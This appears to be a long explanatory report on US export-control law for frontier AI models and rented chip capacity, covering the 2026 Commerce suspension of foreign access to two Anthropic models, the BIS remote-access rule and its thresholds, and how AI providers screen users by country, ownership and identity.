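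Mayer Brown's lawyers raise a second difficulty, which is that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the design data for a missile part. The letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. If the letter controlled the models themselves, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Loveless sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On that view, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of item with civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, but it does not show that the models meet the definition of technology.

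The regulation, by contrast, has a quick and well-established procedure, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The difficulty is that the rule concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's Canadian or British customers and its own foreign staff. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

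The best reply is that the regulation covers the risk that an item will be diverted to a military-intelligence user, as well as direct supply to one. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. A Chinese agency that wanted Fable 5 could go through a company in Singapore or a relay in Frankfurt, and weak location checks make a ban limited to the listed countries easy to get around. This would justify controls well beyond China and Russia. But the same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost any hosted product with a military use, and it would make the regulation's list of countries nearly pointless.

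### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds also require an export, reexport or transfer. BIS had said for 17 years that using software remotely on a server is not an export of the software. The deemed-export rule does not obviously change this, because it applies to a "release" of technology or source code.

A Harvard Law Review essay argues that exchanging prompts and replies with a model is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

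The government could answer that access may amount to handing over the model bit by bit, because users could distill it. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering a program's object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though an engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source code. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulation but weaker as a policy argument, because distilling a model can save a rival time and money, while reverse engineering is usually slow.

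Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising argument, based on the model's outputs. Some answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools. The provider clearly releases an answer to the user, so this theory avoids the difficulty about release. It also fits the gap that BIS left in 2014, when it wrote that technology might be exported even though software was not. But the theory would support a control only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

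Commerce's position was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees who handled the weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review think access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. These employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding them might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Congress may settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power to control such use. The bill is some evidence of this, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubts about powers an agency already has.

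### No ruling and no general rule

A court could have decided some of this in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, filed in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had been building Fable 5 into its products, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Anthropic was not a party. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion asked the judge to set the government's order aside and said it would seek a preliminary court order against its enforcement.

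TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also cited a limit in the emergency-powers law behind many OFAC sanctions, which bars the government from controlling "informational materials". A model's answers could well count as such materials. But Lutnick had not relied on that law, so the argument would have been more useful for blocking a second attempt under it than for defeating the first.

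The case ended before the court ruled on any of these arguments. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after news broke that the order had been lifted. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the order. The government can therefore send a similar letter to another company without having to overcome an adverse judgment, and that company can raise all the same objections.

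Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June that sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Asked what would happen if a company declined, he replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, to a short list of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown does not mention a licence requirement in that case.

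Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know in advance which models it covers. BIS's November 2026 rule moved away from controlling models and applied its new licence requirement to rented computing power. A provider of hosted models still has to watch for sanctions, customers it knows are working on certain weapons, and a letter addressed to it alone.

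In July 2026, China was discussing its own restrictions on foreign access to its leading models, but these discussions did not oblige any company to turn users away. China could extend its existing licensing system for technology exports, which has covered some AI techniques since 2020. A new rule could close hosted services to foreigners and hold back future weights, but it would come too late for the weights that Chinese companies have already published, including those of several of their strongest models.

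## When does the law restrict who may rent computing power?

Between 2023 and November 2026, much of the industry believed that a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best AI chips could lawfully rent them in a third country. A supplier would ship the chips to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, which then sold processing time to the Chinese company over the internet. The chips never went to China, and BIS had advised since 2009 that selling processing time is not an export.

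National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest. The rental trade probably helps explain these imports. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but smuggling made less sense while renting appeared to be lawful. Renting chips to train a model is nearly as good as owning them, because the company keeps the finished weights either way.

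### Earlier attempts to close the gap

BIS came close to addressing the problem in October 2023, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the previous year's chip controls. The rule introduced the parent test for advanced chips. From 17 November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the chips were "to or for" a company that counts as coming from Macau or a D:5 country under that test. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

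The word "to" clearly covers a Singapore subsidiary that buys chips for itself, but the scope of "for" is less clear. A Malaysian company that buys chips to rent to a Beijing firm might be buying them "for" that firm or for its own business. The rule did not expressly mention rented computing power.

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity and ownership of each foreign customer and to keep details such as its address, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. It would not have barred any customer unless the Commerce Department took a further step against particular customers or countries. The Biden administration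 left office a year later without finalizing the proposal.

The Trump administration first addressed rentals in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion framework. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS called it a red flag to supply chips or services to a data centre that trains models for companies from D:5 countries. BIS said it was worried that such models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) adds that a foreign company training such models could be added to the Entity List even if it had broken no rule. The statement gave suppliers good reason to be careful, but it did not require a licence for every large rental.

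BIS also began to regulate remote use through the conditions it attaches to sales. In January 2026, it began to allow some sales of chips of about the H200's class to China, subject to case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register, required the buyer to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. No rule expressly required a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers to do the same.

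### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier amid allegations about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

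The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' total processing performance (TPP). The same requirement applies to anyone who sends the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within one.

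Legally, the licence covers moving or transferring hardware, although renting it out is the use that makes the licence necessary. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia has not been exported, so renting it to a Beijing company appears to fall outside § 744.24. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying to operators of data centres outside the United States. American providers must still follow sanctions and the rules on weapons and military intelligence, but under the January 2024 proposal they would have learned more about who their foreign customers were.

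Law firms disagree about which companies count as restricted. Jones Day includes companies located in a D:5 country and companies that people or organisations there own or control. Milbank includes only companies that have their headquarters in a listed country or whose ultimate parent does. BIS largely settles the question in its own description of § 744.24(a)(1), which bases the licence requirement on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Elsewhere in its explanation, BIS treats ownership and control as something that suppliers and data centres have to investigate.

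Under BIS's wording, a French manufacturer's office in Shanghai does not trigger the requirement when it rents computing power, because the company's headquarters are in France. A joint venture in which two Chinese firms hold 30% each may also fall outside the requirement. A data centre's checks should still identify those shareholders, and it should then ask whether one of them actually runs the company or will use the computing power. The London user's employer is restricted wherever its staff are.

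The rule covers rentals through a middleman as well as direct ones. According to Jones Day, it also applies when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models that it provides to restricted companies. It could therefore cover some hosted AI services, if a company runs a model in a foreign data centre and dedicates enough capacity there to a Chinese client. Capacity would be harder to count for an ordinary API, where thousands of customers share the same chips.

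BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator with 500 chips for a Chinese customer in each of two linked buildings therefore has to count all 1,000 chips.

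Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the restrictions either. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that nobody who knows of a restricted use can rely on that exemption here.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video in an app. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exporter also has to report the arrangement to BIS. The same chip can rank videos or train a chatbot, so a data centre relying on the exception needs to know what its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

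The table shows how these tests apply to some hypothetical rentals of Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the data centre has no other restricted customers. It leaves out other rules that might apply.

| Rental | Does § 744.24 require a licence? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company rents 1,000 chips in Japan | Yes | The ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the total is 15.8 million TPP |
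| The same subsidiary rents 500 chips | No | The total is 7.9 million TPP |
| Shanghai office of a French company rents 1,000 chips in Japan | No, on BIS's wording | The headquarters are in France |
| Singapore-owned company rents 1,000 chips in Japan to train a model for a Beijing company | Yes | A restricted company gets the computing power indirectly |
| Beijing retailer rents 1,000 chips in Japan only to rank its products | No, if the exporter reports it | The recommender exception applies |
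| Beijing company rents 1,000 chips in Virginia | Apparently not | The chips have not left the United States |

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s.

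Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them are enough. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the number of chips a restricted company can rent without a licence will keep falling as chips improve, though the total computing power it can rent will stay the same.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than 1% of the computing power of xAI's first cluster in Memphis, a frontier training cluster that started in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, or some 1.6 billion TPP. The largest clusters have grown since.

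A company could still train a capable model with 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, not counting earlier experiments. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same processing speed for this kind of work. At the same efficiency, 760 H100s would need about 3,670 hours, or five months, to repeat the run. So the threshold should stop a restricted company from renting a cluster for a frontier model of 2026, but not from training a model as good as one of the better ones of 2024.

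WilmerHale also compares the threshold with the AI diffusion framework's exception for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the exception allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half as large, but it limits how much of a data centre's capacity restricted companies can use, not how many chips a buyer can receive. It therefore doesn't affect a data centre with 50,000 chips if all its customers are permitted.

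TPP measures speed, so the threshold apparently doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A restricted company that uses 2,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold with 48,000 chip-hours, while one that uses 700 for three years stays below it with more than 18 million. A limit on total operations would track the size of a training run better, but a supplier would find it much harder to apply before shipping anything.

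It also matters whether BIS counts each restricted customer separately. National Law Review describes the threshold as access for "a company", while WilmerHale's lawyers write that BIS counts access by restricted "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H100s. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they use about 12.6 million TPP. A cautious data centre would add their usage together.

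### What suppliers and data centres have to check

A chip supplier normally has to know its customer, and under § 744.24 it also has to know a good deal about its customer's customers. For example, a supplier selling 2,000 chips to a Japanese data centre would want to know who will rent them, how much capacity each renter will get, where each renter and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether any renter resells computing power or trains models for others. It would also need to know which other data centres are linked to this one.

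The EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" applies here too, so a data centre's refusal or inability to answer is a warning sign. WilmerHale's lawyers explain that if the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a violation. A data centre with ordinary customers can therefore lose its supply of chips because it kept poor records.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted use will need BIS's permission. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in § 744.24(e). The warning matters because the data centre itself may need the licence if its customers change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

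IP addresses help very little when a rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a data centre has to rely on company records. These should show, for instance, whether a Singapore customer's parent company is in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China.

Large rentals are easier to check than chatbot accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year. A data centre has few customers of that size, so it can spend days checking who owns each one. Small customers who exceed the threshold only when their rentals are added together are more of a problem, because the data centre has to run the same checks for much less revenue.

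### Existing rentals and riskier countries

Many data centres were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Those above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS says operators without a licence "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more American chips.

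BIS will consider these licences case by case, whereas it applies a presumption against most direct sales of advanced chips to China. So on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting permission to rent the best chips abroad than to buy them, though the outcome will depend on how BIS decides the first applications.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing each transaction's product, quantity, TPP and parties.

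A Malaysian-owned data centre therefore needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia doesn't need that licence, but it needs one under § 744.24 if it rents enough capacity to restricted companies.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations. BIS does not name the Emirates among the five. The two sources probably differ because the rule restores older requirements for three of the EAR's country groups, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the Emirates were on the combined list for those groups in 2023.

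BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences that could include import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export-control system. This gives Malaysia a reason to monitor its data centres even where its own law does not require it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and transfers of items within foreign countries. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that this power covers all of the new rule. They read the rule as regulating both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide, and they cite BIS's long-standing advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. BIS's earlier call for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act also supports their doubt.

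BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Export law gives this view some support, because it has long let the agency refuse a shipment based on what the recipient will do with it. A rule that bars suppliers from shipping chips to a data centre that will rent them to a Chinese company works the same way. The 2009 advice does not fully rebut this view, because it concerned the sale of computing time, not the earlier shipment of the chips.

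That argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker when a data centre abroad takes on a Chinese customer for chips it already has. BIS calls this a transfer, even though the data centre still owns the chips. The definition of a transfer can cover a change of use, but here the only change is in who buys the service.

Existing rentals are the hardest case for BIS. A data centre that had the same Chinese customer before and after 19 November has not shipped or changed anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would release such an operator from. This may be why the threatened consequence concerns future exports, over which BIS has much clearer authority.

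The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS issued it, but BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act. The rule's origin does not make it invalid, but a company challenging it could ask how far BIS exercised its own judgment.

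### Were the rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals broke the law. It relies on § 744.23, an older section of the EAR, and argues that a supplier can export chips on behalf of a Chinese company without sending them to that company. According to WilmerHale, BIS says this happens if the Chinese company buys the chips, or if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. BIS urges companies that broke this rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

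BIS does not claim that every rental to a Chinese company was illegal. Its best example is a data centre built abroad for a single Chinese tenant, where it is natural to say that the chips were "for" the tenant. BIS can also reconcile its claim with its 2009 advice, since the violation would be exporting the chips, not renting them out.

BIS now says that such remote access has been prohibited since 2023, but hardly anyone outside the government seems to have read the rules that way. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the advisory opinions that American export controls did not bar it before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres contestable. The toaster article is openly incredulous about the 2023 date.

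BIS's own conduct also suggests that a licence was not already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user. If it had been, the agency would probably have said so in its policy statement of May 2025. The 50% figure also counts against such a requirement, because a supplier reading the word "for" in 2023 could hardly have guessed that 49% of a data centre's capacity was acceptable and 51% was not.

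A court might accept BIS's reading for a data centre that a Chinese company alone had planned and filled. Penalties for a supplier that merely knew a data centre had Chinese customers would be much harder to defend, because BIS's published advice supported the supplier. Meanwhile, companies have to decide whether to report conduct that their lawyers may have told them was legal.

The two tests can also give opposite results. Suppose a small data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company. Those 600 chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they are 60% of the data centre's capacity, so BIS would say that the older rule applies. If a data centre with 100,000 chips rents 40,000 to the same company, the rented chips are far above the new threshold but only 40% of capacity. On BIS's account, only the small data centre's supplier should have had a licence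 before November 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument about authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the 2018 statute to let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, much as it controls the item's export. BIS would then no longer have to describe a new customer as a transfer of chips. Because the bill covers access rather than shipment, it could also support rules for Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

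The bill would not ban any rental by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules. It also would not decide whether earlier rentals were illegal, though companies would surely argue that Congress would have had no need to give BIS this power if BIS already had it.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had still not become law. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

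## How do AI companies decide which countries and customers to serve?

Each American AI company chooses which countries to serve, and these companies exclude ordinary users in China through their own terms of service. No general export rule stops those users from using ChatGPT or Claude.

### Country lists

OpenAI keeps one list of supported countries for its API and another for its chatbot, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. It doesn't publish a list of the countries it refuses, so a country missing from the API list is just unsupported. Google publishes a similar list for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models. Google's list doesn't include China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran.

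AI companies' lists of supported countries differ from US export law and from each other. Google serves Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, although all three are in Country Group D:5 of the US export regulations. OpenAI's API list includes Afghanistan, which Google's list omits.

OpenAI did not always strictly enforce its list of countries supported for API access. In June 2024 it emailed developers in China and other unlisted places, warning that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. The current rule covers ChatGPT as well as the API. Anyone who accesses either from an unsupported country, or offers others access there, may have their account blocked or suspended, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

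On the same help page, OpenAI warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, even if they opened the account at home, and that the trouble can continue after they return. It advises them to clear the browser's cache and cookies, try another browser and then contact support, which suggests that something stored on the device, as well as the current IP address, can trigger a refusal. If support can't restore access, it can help the user cancel a subscription.

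OpenAI says that using a payment method from an unsupported country "will" lead to a block, while connecting from one "may". A Chinese student who has just moved to London can therefore lose access when she tries to pay with her Chinese bank card, even though she is now in a supported country.

Anthropic also restricts access by physical location. In July 2025 it told users that Claude.ai was available only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one of the grounds for a ban. That ground doesn't cover someone who opens an account in London and uses it on a trip to Shanghai, but Anthropic also requires all use of its consumer services to comply with its regional policy.

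Users banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out an appeal form, which its safety staff review. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can also request a review. Google's page on available regions offers no appeal and no advice for travellers. These help pages from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't explain what happens to someone who connects through a VPN.

Colab is a Google service that runs people's code on Google's servers. Google's *Available regions* says that the restrictions for Colab users depend on the server's region, which can be far from the user, rather than on the user's own region. A mirror of the page by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows the same note in June 2026.

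Developers have complained of wrongful refusals that may have a similar cause. In a forum post, *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, a team in Melbourne reported that Google rejected its requests with the message "User location is not supported for the API use". Australia is a supported country, but the requests went through servers run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Google probably checked the location of one of those servers instead of the team's. Another developer got the same message when using a server that several lookup services placed in California (*Gemini API Access Issue*). Both cases are self-reported, and Google may have had other reasons to refuse the requests.

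The London user's relay in Frankfurt doesn't affect her eligibility under Google's country list, because the list includes both Germany and the United Kingdom. Who owns her employer matters more, at least to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's majority-ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic introduced its rule against serving organisations controlled from unsupported regions. The company argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. It had also found that companies from these regions were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

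Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms was the first time a provider had pre-emptively cut off customers because of who owned them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic put the cost at "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected.

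A direct stake is easy to check against the rule's 50% threshold. Whether an indirect stake exceeds the threshold depends on how it is calculated, and Anthropic did not specify a method when it announced the rule.

Indirect ownership can be counted in two ways. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70% of a Singapore software firm. The first method multiplies the stakes, which gives 56%, a majority, so the Singapore firm is barred. The second looks for a majority at each link. The Beijing company owns most of the Dutch company, so the whole 70% stake counts as Chinese and the firm is also barred. OFAC counts indirect stakes the second way under its own 50 percent rule for sanctions.

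The two methods can disagree in either direction:

| What the Beijing company owns | Stake in the Singapore firm by multiplication | Stake counted link by link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of a holding company that owns 70% of the firm | 56%: over half | 70%: over half |
| 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the firm | 36%: under half | 60%: over half |
| 80% of a holding company that owns 70% of a second one, which owns 80% of the firm | 44.8%: under half | 80%: over half |
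| 45% of a holding company that owns 60% of the firm, plus 30% of the firm directly | 57%: over half | 30%: under half |

If Anthropic multiplies the stakes along an ownership chain, a firm can easily get around the rule on paper, because each added holding company with a minority shareholder lowers the total. But the 50% figure is only one case of Anthropic's broader ban on control from unsupported regions. In the second and third rows, the Beijing company can outvote the other shareholders at every link, so Anthropic could bar the firm however it calculates the total. The last row is harder to judge because a 45% shareholder may or may not control a company, depending on who holds the other 55% and who appoints the directors.

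The ownership figure also refers to stakes held by companies. If a Chinese citizen living in London owns all of a British start-up, no company in China owns any of it. Anthropic would have to decide whether the owner's nationality or ties to China amount to control from China, and the announcement gives no test for that.

### What a provider can find out about ownership

A company's registration number is the easiest evidence to get. Anthropic asks for it in business verification, along with the legal name, the address and the applicant's photo ID (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks, which may compare the applicant's answers with business-registration or tax records and include "compliance or risk screening". Neither company lists a shareholder register or an ownership chart among the items to prepare.

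A provider can look up a company by its registration number, but how much it learns depends on the country. British companies generally have to name on a public register anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not publish shareholders' names. Even a good register usually shows only a company's direct parent, so a provider following the chain in the third row of the table would need records from several countries.

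A provider could ask a large customer for the missing documents: a certified list of shareholders, an ownership chart, audited accounts that name the parent company, and a signed promise to report changes. Stock-exchange filings help if the parent is listed. But a provider of hosted models may have thousands of business customers who each spend a few hundred dollars a month, and it can hardly collect all these documents from each of them.

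Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the regional policy. Because Anthropic doesn't have to prove who owns a firm first, a firm that refuses to explain its ownership risks suspension. A permitted firm with a complicated structure can also lose access while it gathers documents to show who owns it.

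### When providers ask for identity documents

Most people can still use a chatbot without proving their identity, but Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. A privacy policy formalised this in July, and Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that it covered consumer accounts but not API or business plans. By late August Anthropic had added verification for businesses. It says it may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity, safety and compliance checks.

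The user photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to decide an appeal.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations using its API and linked it to its more advanced models (Business Standard (2025)). It now says more generally that it may require verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. It also occasionally asks users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services at all, and makes no exceptions (OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

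Anthropic accepts identity documents from "most countries", while OpenAI requires one from a country on its supported list. OpenAI would therefore reject the London user's Chinese passport, even though she lives in a supported country. OpenAI accepts only physical residence permits, and Britain has replaced its residence cards with digital records, so she would probably need a British driving licence.

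This requirement adds a document's issuing country to a rule that is otherwise about location. The issuing country is still a poor test of nationality, because a foreign resident can have a local driving licence.

OpenAI also gives users less opportunity to correct a mistake than Anthropic does. Its staff cannot override a failed verification or give more details about the decision, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and then invites the user to contact it. Users who fail OpenAI's check keep their accounts and whatever access they already had.

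### Vetting for models with hacking skills

Both companies vet users most closely for cybersecurity work, where the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme after the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers and covers Mythos models from 5.1 onwards and Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onwards. Approval relaxes safeguards that would otherwise block some security work.

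| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the security work and basic account security | None, but individual access covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | The above, plus evidence of genuine testing work, background checks on staff and stricter security | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
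| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a reason why the lower tier is not enough | 25 | None |

A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show Anthropic a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

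The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic doesn't explain how much influence officials have, or whether they object to applicants from particular countries. Its lists of what to prepare don't include separate questions about citizenship or shareholders, although a passport shows citizenship and a registration number can be used to find shareholders. The programme mainly establishes whether an applicant is a real security team. A competent, accredited firm could still have a parent company in Beijing, so Anthropic also needs the ownership check.

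OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which has tiers called Blue and Red. Individuals must be at least 18 (OpenAI), and account checks cover identity verification and hardware security keys, which are physical devices for logging in (OpenAI). Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use.

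There is little public evidence of how accurately either programme sorts applicants. In September 2026, some users complained in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that OpenAI had approved them but their access had then vanished without explanation, in one case after a day. The thread does not show whether OpenAI had found a problem or made a technical error. Neither company states on its programme pages how many applicants it rejects, or how many it rejects because of their country.

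### Where a request is processed

Customers can often choose where a provider processes their requests, but this choice does not determine who may use the model. Anthropic's API has a data residency setting called `inference_geo`, which selects where the model runs for each request. The default, "global", allows processing in any available location. Choosing "us" keeps processing in the United States and costs 10% more on recent models (Anthropic).

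An administrator can also restrict which processing locations a team may choose, and the API returns an error if a request specifies any other. The error depends on the location selected, not on where the user is, although it looks like a geographic block. A user in Nairobi can have her request processed in the United States, and an American who leaves the setting on "global" may have his processed abroad. Selecting "us" also doesn't change the fact that the London user's employer is Chinese-owned.

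Anthropic's US-only inference option for large organisations does not change where their data is stored, which Anthropic controls separately, or where connected services such as Slack process data (Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*). Customers mostly want these settings to comply with privacy law, industry rules or company policy.

In *Geographic cross-Region inference*, Amazon's cloud business AWS distinguishes the "source Region", the group of data centres where a customer makes a request, from the "destination Regions" where AWS may process it. A company in Singapore can run its software in an AWS data centre in Virginia, so even the source Region may be on a different continent from the software's users.

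### Cloud platforms and resellers

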